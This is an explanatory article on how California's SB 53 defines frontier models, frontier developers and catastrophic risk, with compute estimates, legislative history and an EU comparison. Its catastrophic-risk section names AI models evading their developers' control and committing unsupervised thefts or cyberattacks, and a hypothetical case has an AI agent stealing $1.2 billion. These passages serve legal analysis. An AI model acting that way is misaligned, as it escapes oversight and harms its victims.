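# How California SB 53 defines frontier models, frontier developers and catastrophic risk

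## What the three definitions say

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced in the field. Developers must publish how they manage the worst risks, report serious incidents to the state and leave their staff free to report safety concerns. The law doesn't license models or require them to pass a safety test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting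 even stronger* (2026), Newsom recommended much tougher rules, including a state power to order an emergency shutdown, but these are not yet law.

The definitions sit in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added. They are nested. A frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model, and a catastrophic risk is a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. So a model that falls short of the first definition can't pose a "catastrophic risk" in the law's sense, whatever it does in the world. (The whistleblower rules are an exception.)

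### Frontier model

A frontier model must be a foundation model, which the Legislature defined as a model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The models behind general chatbots easily meet this definition, but a model trained on weather records purely to forecast weather does not, no matter how much computing went into it.

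The training must also have used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication; integer operations work on whole numbers and floating-point operations on numbers with a fractional part. The threshold of 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion, is a total, not a rate. People sometimes confuse the two: the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, mistakenly gives the compute threshold of an earlier bill as 10^26 operations "per second".

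Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days if each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and averaged 40 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to measuring training compute, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

SB 53 contains no method for doing the count. A developer can work from its hardware records, as above, or from the size of the model and its training data, using a common rule of thumb:

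training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four. If the developer goes through the same data twice, every token counts twice. In a "mixture of experts" model, where each token passes through only part of the network, Epoch AI counts only the parameters in the active part.

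Three hypothetical models show how this works out:

- A model with 1 trillion active parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 covers it.
- A model with 400 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens. 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, a little over a third of the line. SB 53 doesn't cover it.
- A developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the long first stage on general data, and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and SB 53 covers the model.

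The last of these qualifies only because the total has to include the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model can therefore become a frontier model months after its first training run ended. It's arguable what belongs in the reinforcement learning figure, because the model generates many trial answers during that stage, which also takes operations. The natural reading is that these operations count, since the law refers to "computing for" these stages without listing exceptions, but this isn't explicit.

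Developers can settle such questions from their logs, but outsiders mostly can't. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, so the second model above could have used as many as 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which would exceed the threshold.

### Frontier developer and large frontier developer

A frontier developer is a person (which can mean a company) who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. The intention matters because a model halfway through training may not have used that much yet. A company that starts a run in March and plans to take it to 2 × 10^26 operations by June is a frontier developer in March. A company that starts a smaller run and later decides to extend it presumably becomes one when the plan changes, though an outsider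 would find it hard to prove the date.

A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. A company that only sells access to someone else's model is not covered by the definition. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models to check whether the law applies to them, which is sensible but broader than the statutory term. Firms that fine-tune another company's model are harder to classify, because the text does not make clear whose computing operations they must count.

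A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. So a lab with $40 million in sales is large if a retailer with $2 billion in sales owns it, but the revenue of an investor with a small stake and no control doesn't count. Gross revenue is income from any line of business before costs, so a company can lose billions and still be large. Money raised from investors isn't revenue, so a startup that has raised $3 billion and sold almost nothing is not a large frontier developer.

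Under the calendar-year rule, a lab that takes in $300 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. The threshold remains $500 million unless the Legislature changes it, though the Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions.

The two tiers carry quite different duties:

| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
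|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Published safety framework, with a review at least once a year | No | Yes, and the developer must follow it |
| Summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
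| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same |
| Ban on materially misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

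SB 53's penalty section applies only to "a large frontier developer", according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't seek a fine under that section. Employees of either kind of company can still sue over retaliation.

### Catastrophic risk

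The safety framework, the risk assessments and much of the incident reporting depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. To count, a risk must meet all of several conditions. The usual summary, "50 deaths or $1 billion", fairly describes one of them. The Assembly committee used nearly those words in its analysis.

A catastrophic risk must be "a foreseeable and material risk". The term covers harm a developer can foresee, so nobody needs to have died. It excludes outcomes that no one could have anticipated and dangers too slight to take seriously. The Legislature attached no probability to "foreseeable" or "material", so lawyers could dispute whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered epidemic qualifies.

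The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also be something that "will materially contribute" to the harm. Including storage makes sense because thieves can copy an unreleased model from a server. The model needn't be the main cause of the harm, and a human terrorist can bear most of the blame. But using a chatbot only to correct the grammar of a ransom note wouldn't count as a material contribution. The Future of Privacy Forum considered California's test broader than the one in the New York bill then awaiting the governor's decision, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

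The harm threshold is met if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if property losses exceed $1 billion. The popular version is narrower than the law because it leaves out serious injuries. Under the law, serious injuries to 51 people are enough, even if all of them survive. The two kinds of harm can't be combined to reach the threshold, so 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would not meet it.

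Property can be "tangible or intangible", which plausibly includes things like stolen data or cryptocurrency. However, section 22757.16, which is separate from the definitions, provides that "loss of value of equity" doesn't count as property damage or loss. If a cyberattack did $300 million of damage to a company's systems and its shares lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count.

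The harm must also arise from "a single incident", which excludes harm that builds up gradually. A million frauds of $2,000 each would cost the victims $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the damage threshold. SB 53 does not define "incident".

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
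- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Summaries misstate this condition most often. The National Law Review's definition includes the single incident but omits the conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the harm threshold, which would mean that any unsupervised cyberattack qualifies, however little damage it does. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a short explainer, correctly ties the deaths and financial damage to both a single incident and those kinds of conduct.

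Requiring specific conduct as well as harm makes a large difference. If a model running a city's traffic signals makes an ordinary error and 100 people die, the harm threshold is met, but the event falls outside the definition because it involved no weapon, crime or escape from control. The definition also seems to leave out a fairly central worry about AI and hacking, a cyberattack in which a model does the technical work while a human hacker directs each step. Even if the attack caused $10 billion in damage, it would seem not to count because the human supervision was meaningful.

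A risk that meets every condition still does not count as catastrophic if one of three exclusions applies. The first covers information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software where the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm, which mostly repeats an existing condition.

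The whistleblower rules in the Labor Code repeat the definition of catastrophic risk but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model". They can therefore protect an employee who handles these risks at a frontier developer and reports one from a smaller model that the rest of the act doesn't cover.

### Three invented cases

Suppose someone with a little laboratory training uses a frontier model to produce and release a pathogen, and 200 people die or fall seriously ill. The model helped the attacker troubleshoot failed experiments until one worked. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could give this kind of help, the risk was foreseeable. The help contributed materially to the harm, which came from a single release and exceeded the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A human was in charge throughout, but the condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks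 and crimes, not to weapons. This was therefore a catastrophic risk even before the attack, when the developer should have been assessing it.

The developer's best defence would be the exclusion for public information, which might succeed if the model had only repeated a protocol from a published paper. The defence is weaker if the model helped troubleshoot a particular failed experiment, because that kind of help is harder to find in public sources. If the model had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the developer wouldn't need this defence, because the model wouldn't be a frontier model.

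If an AI agent, without supervision, commits sixty separate thefts of $20 million each, the losses total $1.2 billion. The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised theft, but it also requires more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and each theft is 2 percent of that amount. If the thefts really are separate, with different victims, methods and dates, they don't meet the definition.

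The answer would be less clear if the agent had robbed all sixty victims over one weekend through the same software flaw, because a prosecutor could call the whole campaign one incident. The act's instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes would support that argument. Still, "single" has to exclude something, and sixty unconnected thefts look like the clearest example.

In the last case, investigators link a chatbot built on a frontier model to 80 suicides over two years. The case falls outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk for at least two reasons, although it would count under the popular summary because more than 50 people died. First, the deaths happened in 80 separate events. Second, the conduct isn't on the statute's list. Talking someone towards suicide involves none of the listed kinds of weapon and no escape from control, and California treats encouraging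 suicide as a separate offence from murder. Material contribution would also be disputed for each death.

California law addresses such deaths separately. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, cites adolescent suicides linked to chatbots among the reasons for acting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 1119*, people injured by a violation of the companion-chatbot law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

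## Where the numbers came from, 2023 to September 2025

The compute threshold is the oldest number in SB 53, and California took it from the federal government. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California lawmakers later repeated that phrase word for word. Companies had to describe the training, disclose who held the finished model's weights (the parameters that training produces) and share the results of safety tests. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

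The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Biden seems to have meant the number as a stopgap, because it applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. No publicly known model had used that much computing in October 2023. Nearly eight months later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, still put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of it. The threshold was therefore probably meant to cover the next generation of models, not existing ones.

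President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then the number had reached Sacramento.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 Wiener wrote SB 1047, a much more demanding bill than SB 53. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The compute threshold was again 10^26. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster also matches the one in Biden's executive order, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second, so the drafters almost certainly drew on that order.

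The Assembly committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" and acknowledged that the threshold was uncertain. It thought GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, could possibly cause a critical harm but probably wouldn't. It said that better training data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. It also said that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that rigorously testing them would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed.

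SB 1047's second condition was that training had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. This was mostly a reassurance to smaller companies. The committee stressed that only the Legislature could change the cost threshold, and the blogger thezvi argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the threshold made clear the bill applied only to a handful of big companies.

Because prices change, a cost threshold can cover one training run and exclude an identical one. The training run described earlier, with 30,000 chips working for about 96 days, takes roughly 69 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and SB 1047 covers the model. If the price falls to $1.40, the same run costs $97 million and SB 1047 does not cover it. SB 53 has no cost test, so cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because more companies can afford to cross its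 computing threshold.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result, and below that threshold the original developer stayed responsible. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. The committee doubted that the operations threshold made sense. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is tiny compared with the 13 trillion tokens in GPT-4's leaked specifications. The rule did specify whose operations to count, which SB 53 does not.

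In the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom, "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. Wiener put no number on "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths, for example, were enough. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, as SB 53 later did.

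Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the public would have a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the message at length a year later.

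The point about small models is a good argument against any compute threshold. Newsom's alternative seems weaker for the harms SB 1047 was about. Whether a model runs in a hospital or a bank matters a great deal for unfair decisions, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever it runs. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10^26 but much lighter duties, which suggests that the duties had been the bigger obstacle.

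### The California Report on scope

After the veto Newsom convened a working group under three academics and policy experts: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on 17 June 2025. The chapter on scoping, meaning who and what a law should cover, compares four kinds of threshold:

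- developer-level thresholds, which depend on facts about the company, such as its size
- cost-level thresholds, which depend on what went into the model, such as training compute or money
- model-level thresholds, which depend on what the model can do, such as its scores on tests of capability
- impact-level thresholds, which depend on how widely people use the model

The group also asked how early anyone can tell whether a threshold applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. Test scores are more closely related to the danger, but they require a model to test. User numbers are available even later, and they would miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

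The Assembly committee quotes the group as writing that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". The group still thought compute was perhaps the most attractive cost-level metric, because others, such as the size of the data set or the money spent, are hard to compare between developers. It rejected reliance on any single metric and pointed to the EU's AI Act, which has a default compute threshold but lets regulators consider other evidence, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Above all, it wanted governments to be able to update the thresholds and to replace the metrics altogether.

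It was more negative about developer-level thresholds, which it called "generally undesirable". They could miss small companies with influential and risky models (the group's example was the Chinese company DeepSeek), and they could cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids the second error because its revenue threshold applies only to frontier developers. It could still make the first, because after an initial compute filter it sorts developers by revenue, not by what their models can do.

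### SB 53, draft by draft

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill mainly about whistleblowers. In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented it as applying the working group's report to a small number of well-resourced companies. The table tracks the definitions from the July version to the enacted text.

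| | 8 July 2025 | Committee amendments, 16 July | 5 September, later enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | Same, expressly including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same |
| Revenue line | None | More than $100 million; no duties below it | More than $500 million, including affiliates; lighter duties below it |
| Models covered | A covered developer's foundation models, unless it explains why it leaves some out | Same | Frontier models only |
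| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Kind of event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Same | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | Same | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Exclusions | None | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution; lost share value doesn't count |
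| Changes to who is covered | The Attorney General may make regulations | Same | The Department of Technology advises and the Legislature decides |

The July draft justified the 10^26 threshold with a finding that it captured the current frontier and "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". That reason concerns who can afford compliance and has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The enacted law omits the finding.

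The source of the harm figures is less well documented. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025, had almost the same figures (at least 100 people or at least $1 billion), so the two bills plausibly share an origin. The Assembly committee explained only that a high threshold would capture "the most dire situations". Nobody seems to have publicly explained why the property figure is twice the $500 million in SB 1047.

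The threshold fell from 100 people to 50 in the committee's amendments of 16 July, though many summaries of the bill's history associate the change with September. The committee's analysis gives reasons for each of the main amendments but doesn't mention this one. The new figure appears only in the marked-up text, after a sentence introducing "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". No public record shows who asked for the change or why. It widened the law, but probably not by much, because developers assess risks in advance and few scenarios that could kill or injure 51 people would reliably stop short of 101.

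#### The revenue line

The July text had no dollar threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted this as a difference from both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The Assembly committee added one, citing the working group's doubts about relying on compute alone, the need to spare startups, and the AI company Anthropic, which had mentioned $100 million in a transparency proposal on 7 July.

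It is strange that the committee responded to the report's doubts about compute by adding a developer-level threshold, since the working group had advised against that kind. Anthropic had suggested a threshold of around $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The committee used only a revenue test, so SB 53 treats a well-funded lab with almost no sales as small, though the spending test would have covered it.

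By 2 September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reported that legislators had reduced the requirements for companies below $500 million partly because the tech industry asked them to. This explains why the threshold rose, but there is no public explanation of why it was set at $500 million rather than, say, $250 million.

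Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said in a 17 September interview that he couldn't recall many of the details. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a committee later disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allowed but didn't require it to withhold them.

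The increase clearly narrowed the law, but the September text also extended some duties to companies that the July amendments had left out. Take three companies that have each trained a frontier model:

- One with $300 million in revenue would have had the full duties under the July amendments. Under the enacted law it has only the lighter ones.
- One with $50 million would have had no duties under the July amendments. Under the enacted law it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents.
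- One with $800 million has the full duties under either version.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the aim of the final design as covering the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies.

#### The narrower definition of catastrophe

The other September changes get less attention than the revenue threshold, though some probably matter more. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups set out the changes they wanted in a letter, which the Assembly committee printed. They objected that the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" vastly expanded the definition of catastrophic risk. They also objected to including models that merely "assist" in a cyberattack, since ordinary software can do that too, and to the bill's lack of a definition for a "frontier" model. They wanted to exclude blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available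 data, non-material contributions and "federation operation", which presumably meant federal operations.

They got most of what they asked for, though extortion and theft stayed in. The changes fit the committee's account of addressing the opposition's concerns, but that doesn't prove the letter caused them. The committee gave no separate reason for ignoring losses in share value.

The July wording would have covered two of the cases discussed earlier. Sixty unsupervised thefts of $20 million each could easily be one "scheme", so the $1.2 billion in losses would have exceeded the damage threshold. A $10 billion cyberattack in which a human hacker directed the model at every step would also have counted, because the model had assisted. For risks like these, the September edits narrowed the law far more than lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 widened it.

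The exclusion for public information had some basis in principle. The working group had urged policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. A model that repeats what anyone can look up adds little risk. Dropping human-directed cyberattacks is harder to defend on that ground, because a model that does the technical work for an unskilled attacker adds a lot.

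#### Who can change the numbers

The July draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, after considering whether companies could tell in advance that the law applied to them, how complicated the test was and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These factors were close to the working group's criteria. The trade groups objected to "unfettered or unchecked authority" for the Attorney General and suggested that an annual review by a legislative committee might work better. The power was still in the bill on 2 September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By 5 September, legislators had replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

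The proposed power would have let the Attorney General quickly change the 10^26 line or switch to a different metric for the leading companies, as the working group had asked. It was never as broad as the trade groups made it sound. The July draft already barred the Attorney General from bringing in developers that were poorly resourced or well behind the frontier, however dangerous their models. For those developers, the Attorney General could only propose legislation. The department can only recommend changes to the line or the metric, though it may suggest criteria based on capabilities.

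In a September letter printed by the Assembly committee, the trade groups still argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk and not its developer's size. They again gave DeepSeek as an example of what the revenue threshold would miss. DeepSeek is a poor example, because SB 53 would exclude its V3 model even without a revenue threshold. The company's published figures for V3, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the compute threshold.

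## Who is covered: the compute and revenue lines since 2025

Sources disagree about whether any model has crossed SB 53's compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs and that no model meets it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts thought a few models had already crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

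Brookings is wrong about this. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released that February, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI labels the estimate high-precision, and even if the true figure were a third of that, Grok-3 would still be over the line. The gap was never several orders of magnitude either, because Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25, which is one order of magnitude below the threshold. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

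The evidence for other companies' 2025 models is weaker. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the line, apparently by working backwards from its scores on standard tests. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it knew, and an error that large could put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used a figure of around $200 million for training GPT-4.5, against about $500 million for Grok 4. If compute rises in line with cost, GPT-4.5 used roughly 2 × 10^26. OpenAI had therefore probably crossed the line by then, but nobody outside the company could be sure.

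Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is a similar case. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It labels the estimate speculative, which in its *Data on AI Models* means the true figure could be up to 30 times larger or smaller.

Public estimates of training compute for 2026 models are scarce, but spending offers a clue. At $2 per chip-hour, a run that just reaches the threshold costs about $139 million, as worked out earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 70 such runs. Much of that money goes to serving customers and running experiments, but it would be surprising if the company's newest flagship models had stayed below the threshold.

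According to a guess in the forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario.

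### Which companies

SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish compute figures, but they know their own compute and revenue, so their behaviour is better evidence of who is covered than outside estimates. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements and described itself as a frontier AI developer. It's hard to see why Anthropic would take on a legal duty that it thought didn't apply, though a cautious company might comply before it had to.

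Brookings counts five to eight companies as covered and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This contradicts its claim that no model meets the threshold, since a company without a frontier model isn't a large frontier developer however much it earns. It also doesn't name xAI, the clearest case. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, no Microsoft model was above even 10^25, and Meta's largest, the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, was at 5.2 × 10^25. Either company may have crossed the threshold since then.

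OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all appear to be large frontier developers, Meta probably is, and Microsoft's status is unclear. All six probably exceed the revenue threshold. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts toward xAI's total because SpaceX is an affiliate.

### The EU's lower line

The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute, but its thresholds are lower and it gives the regulator more discretion. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it would generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the stricter category of models with systemic risk.

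| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line for the strictest rules | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Can a developer above the line contest its status? | No | Yes, by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Can the regulator add a model below the line? | No | Yes, the Commission can designate it |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million for the full duties | None |
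| Who can move the compute line | The Legislature | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or Council objects |
| Firm that modifies another company's model | Unclear | Takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute |

A chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, is at half of SB 53's compute threshold, so it isn't a frontier model. Its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it, and harm it causes can't count as a catastrophic risk except under the whistleblower rules.

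If the company offers the same chatbot in the EU, its model is at five times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, which applies regardless of the company's revenue. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that this particular model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

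The EU's line therefore covers many more companies. Epoch AI's 33 models came from 12 developers, including France's Mistral and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Of the models with a numerical compute estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above California's line.

Designation matters most for efficient models. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is below both lines, but the Commission, unlike California, could still designate it after considering its test results, number of users and other evidence.

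The EU's compute threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the EU AI Act allows updates but contains no formula for making them.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose a startup spends roughly $140,000 to fine-tune a frontier model, adding 10^23 operations to the 3 × 10^26 already used to train it. It is not obvious whether this makes the startup a frontier developer.

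The argument that the startup is covered rests on the definition of a frontier model. The compute total includes the original training run and later changes, so the fine-tuned version is far above the threshold, and the startup did train it in some sense. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the total as including modifications "applied to the model", which leaves open who applied them.

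The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading. It requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the startup has used a three-thousandth of what the original developer did. This is the better reading, because if the original compute counted toward a fine-tuner's total, the condition about what a person has used would have almost no effect, and thousands of small businesses would have to publish transparency reports. The Legislature can't have wanted that from a law about frontier AI. But no court has ruled on the question, which a clear sentence in the statute would have settled.

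Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

Neither approach is always stricter, assuming that SB 53 counts only the modifier's own operations:

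- A firm spends 9 × 10^25 operations modifying a model that took 2 × 10^26. That is 45 percent of the original, so the EU treats the firm as a provider. SB 53 doesn't cover it, because it used less than 10^26 itself.
- A firm spends 1.2 × 10^26 operations modifying a model that took 6 × 10^26. That is only 20 percent, so under the EU's rule the firm doesn't become a provider. SB 53 covers it.

Oddly, under California's version, a firm could use 9 × 10^25 operations to make someone else's frontier model much more dangerous and have no obligations under the act.

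### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Critics of the compute line mostly accept that more compute has tended to produce more capable models, but they object that the line stays fixed while the relationship between compute and capability keeps shifting. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would need only about 5 × 10^25 by the end of January 2027, so the law would cover the older model but not an equally capable new one.

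Ranking models by training compute can also put a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had put more work into post-training, the stage after the long initial run, and Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial run's compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes a similar point about Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

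Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, also complicates the compute count. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. SB 53 has no rule on this, and the natural reading is that the total shouldn't include it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost exceeded $5 million.

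SB 53 also does not count the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often do better when given more of this compute. Two users can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, a difference that its training compute does not reflect.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers the main defence of the compute line, arguing that compute may serve as a first filter that is easy to apply before there is a model to test. If the filter catches a harmless model, the burden on its developer is modest, since SB 53 mainly requires documents.

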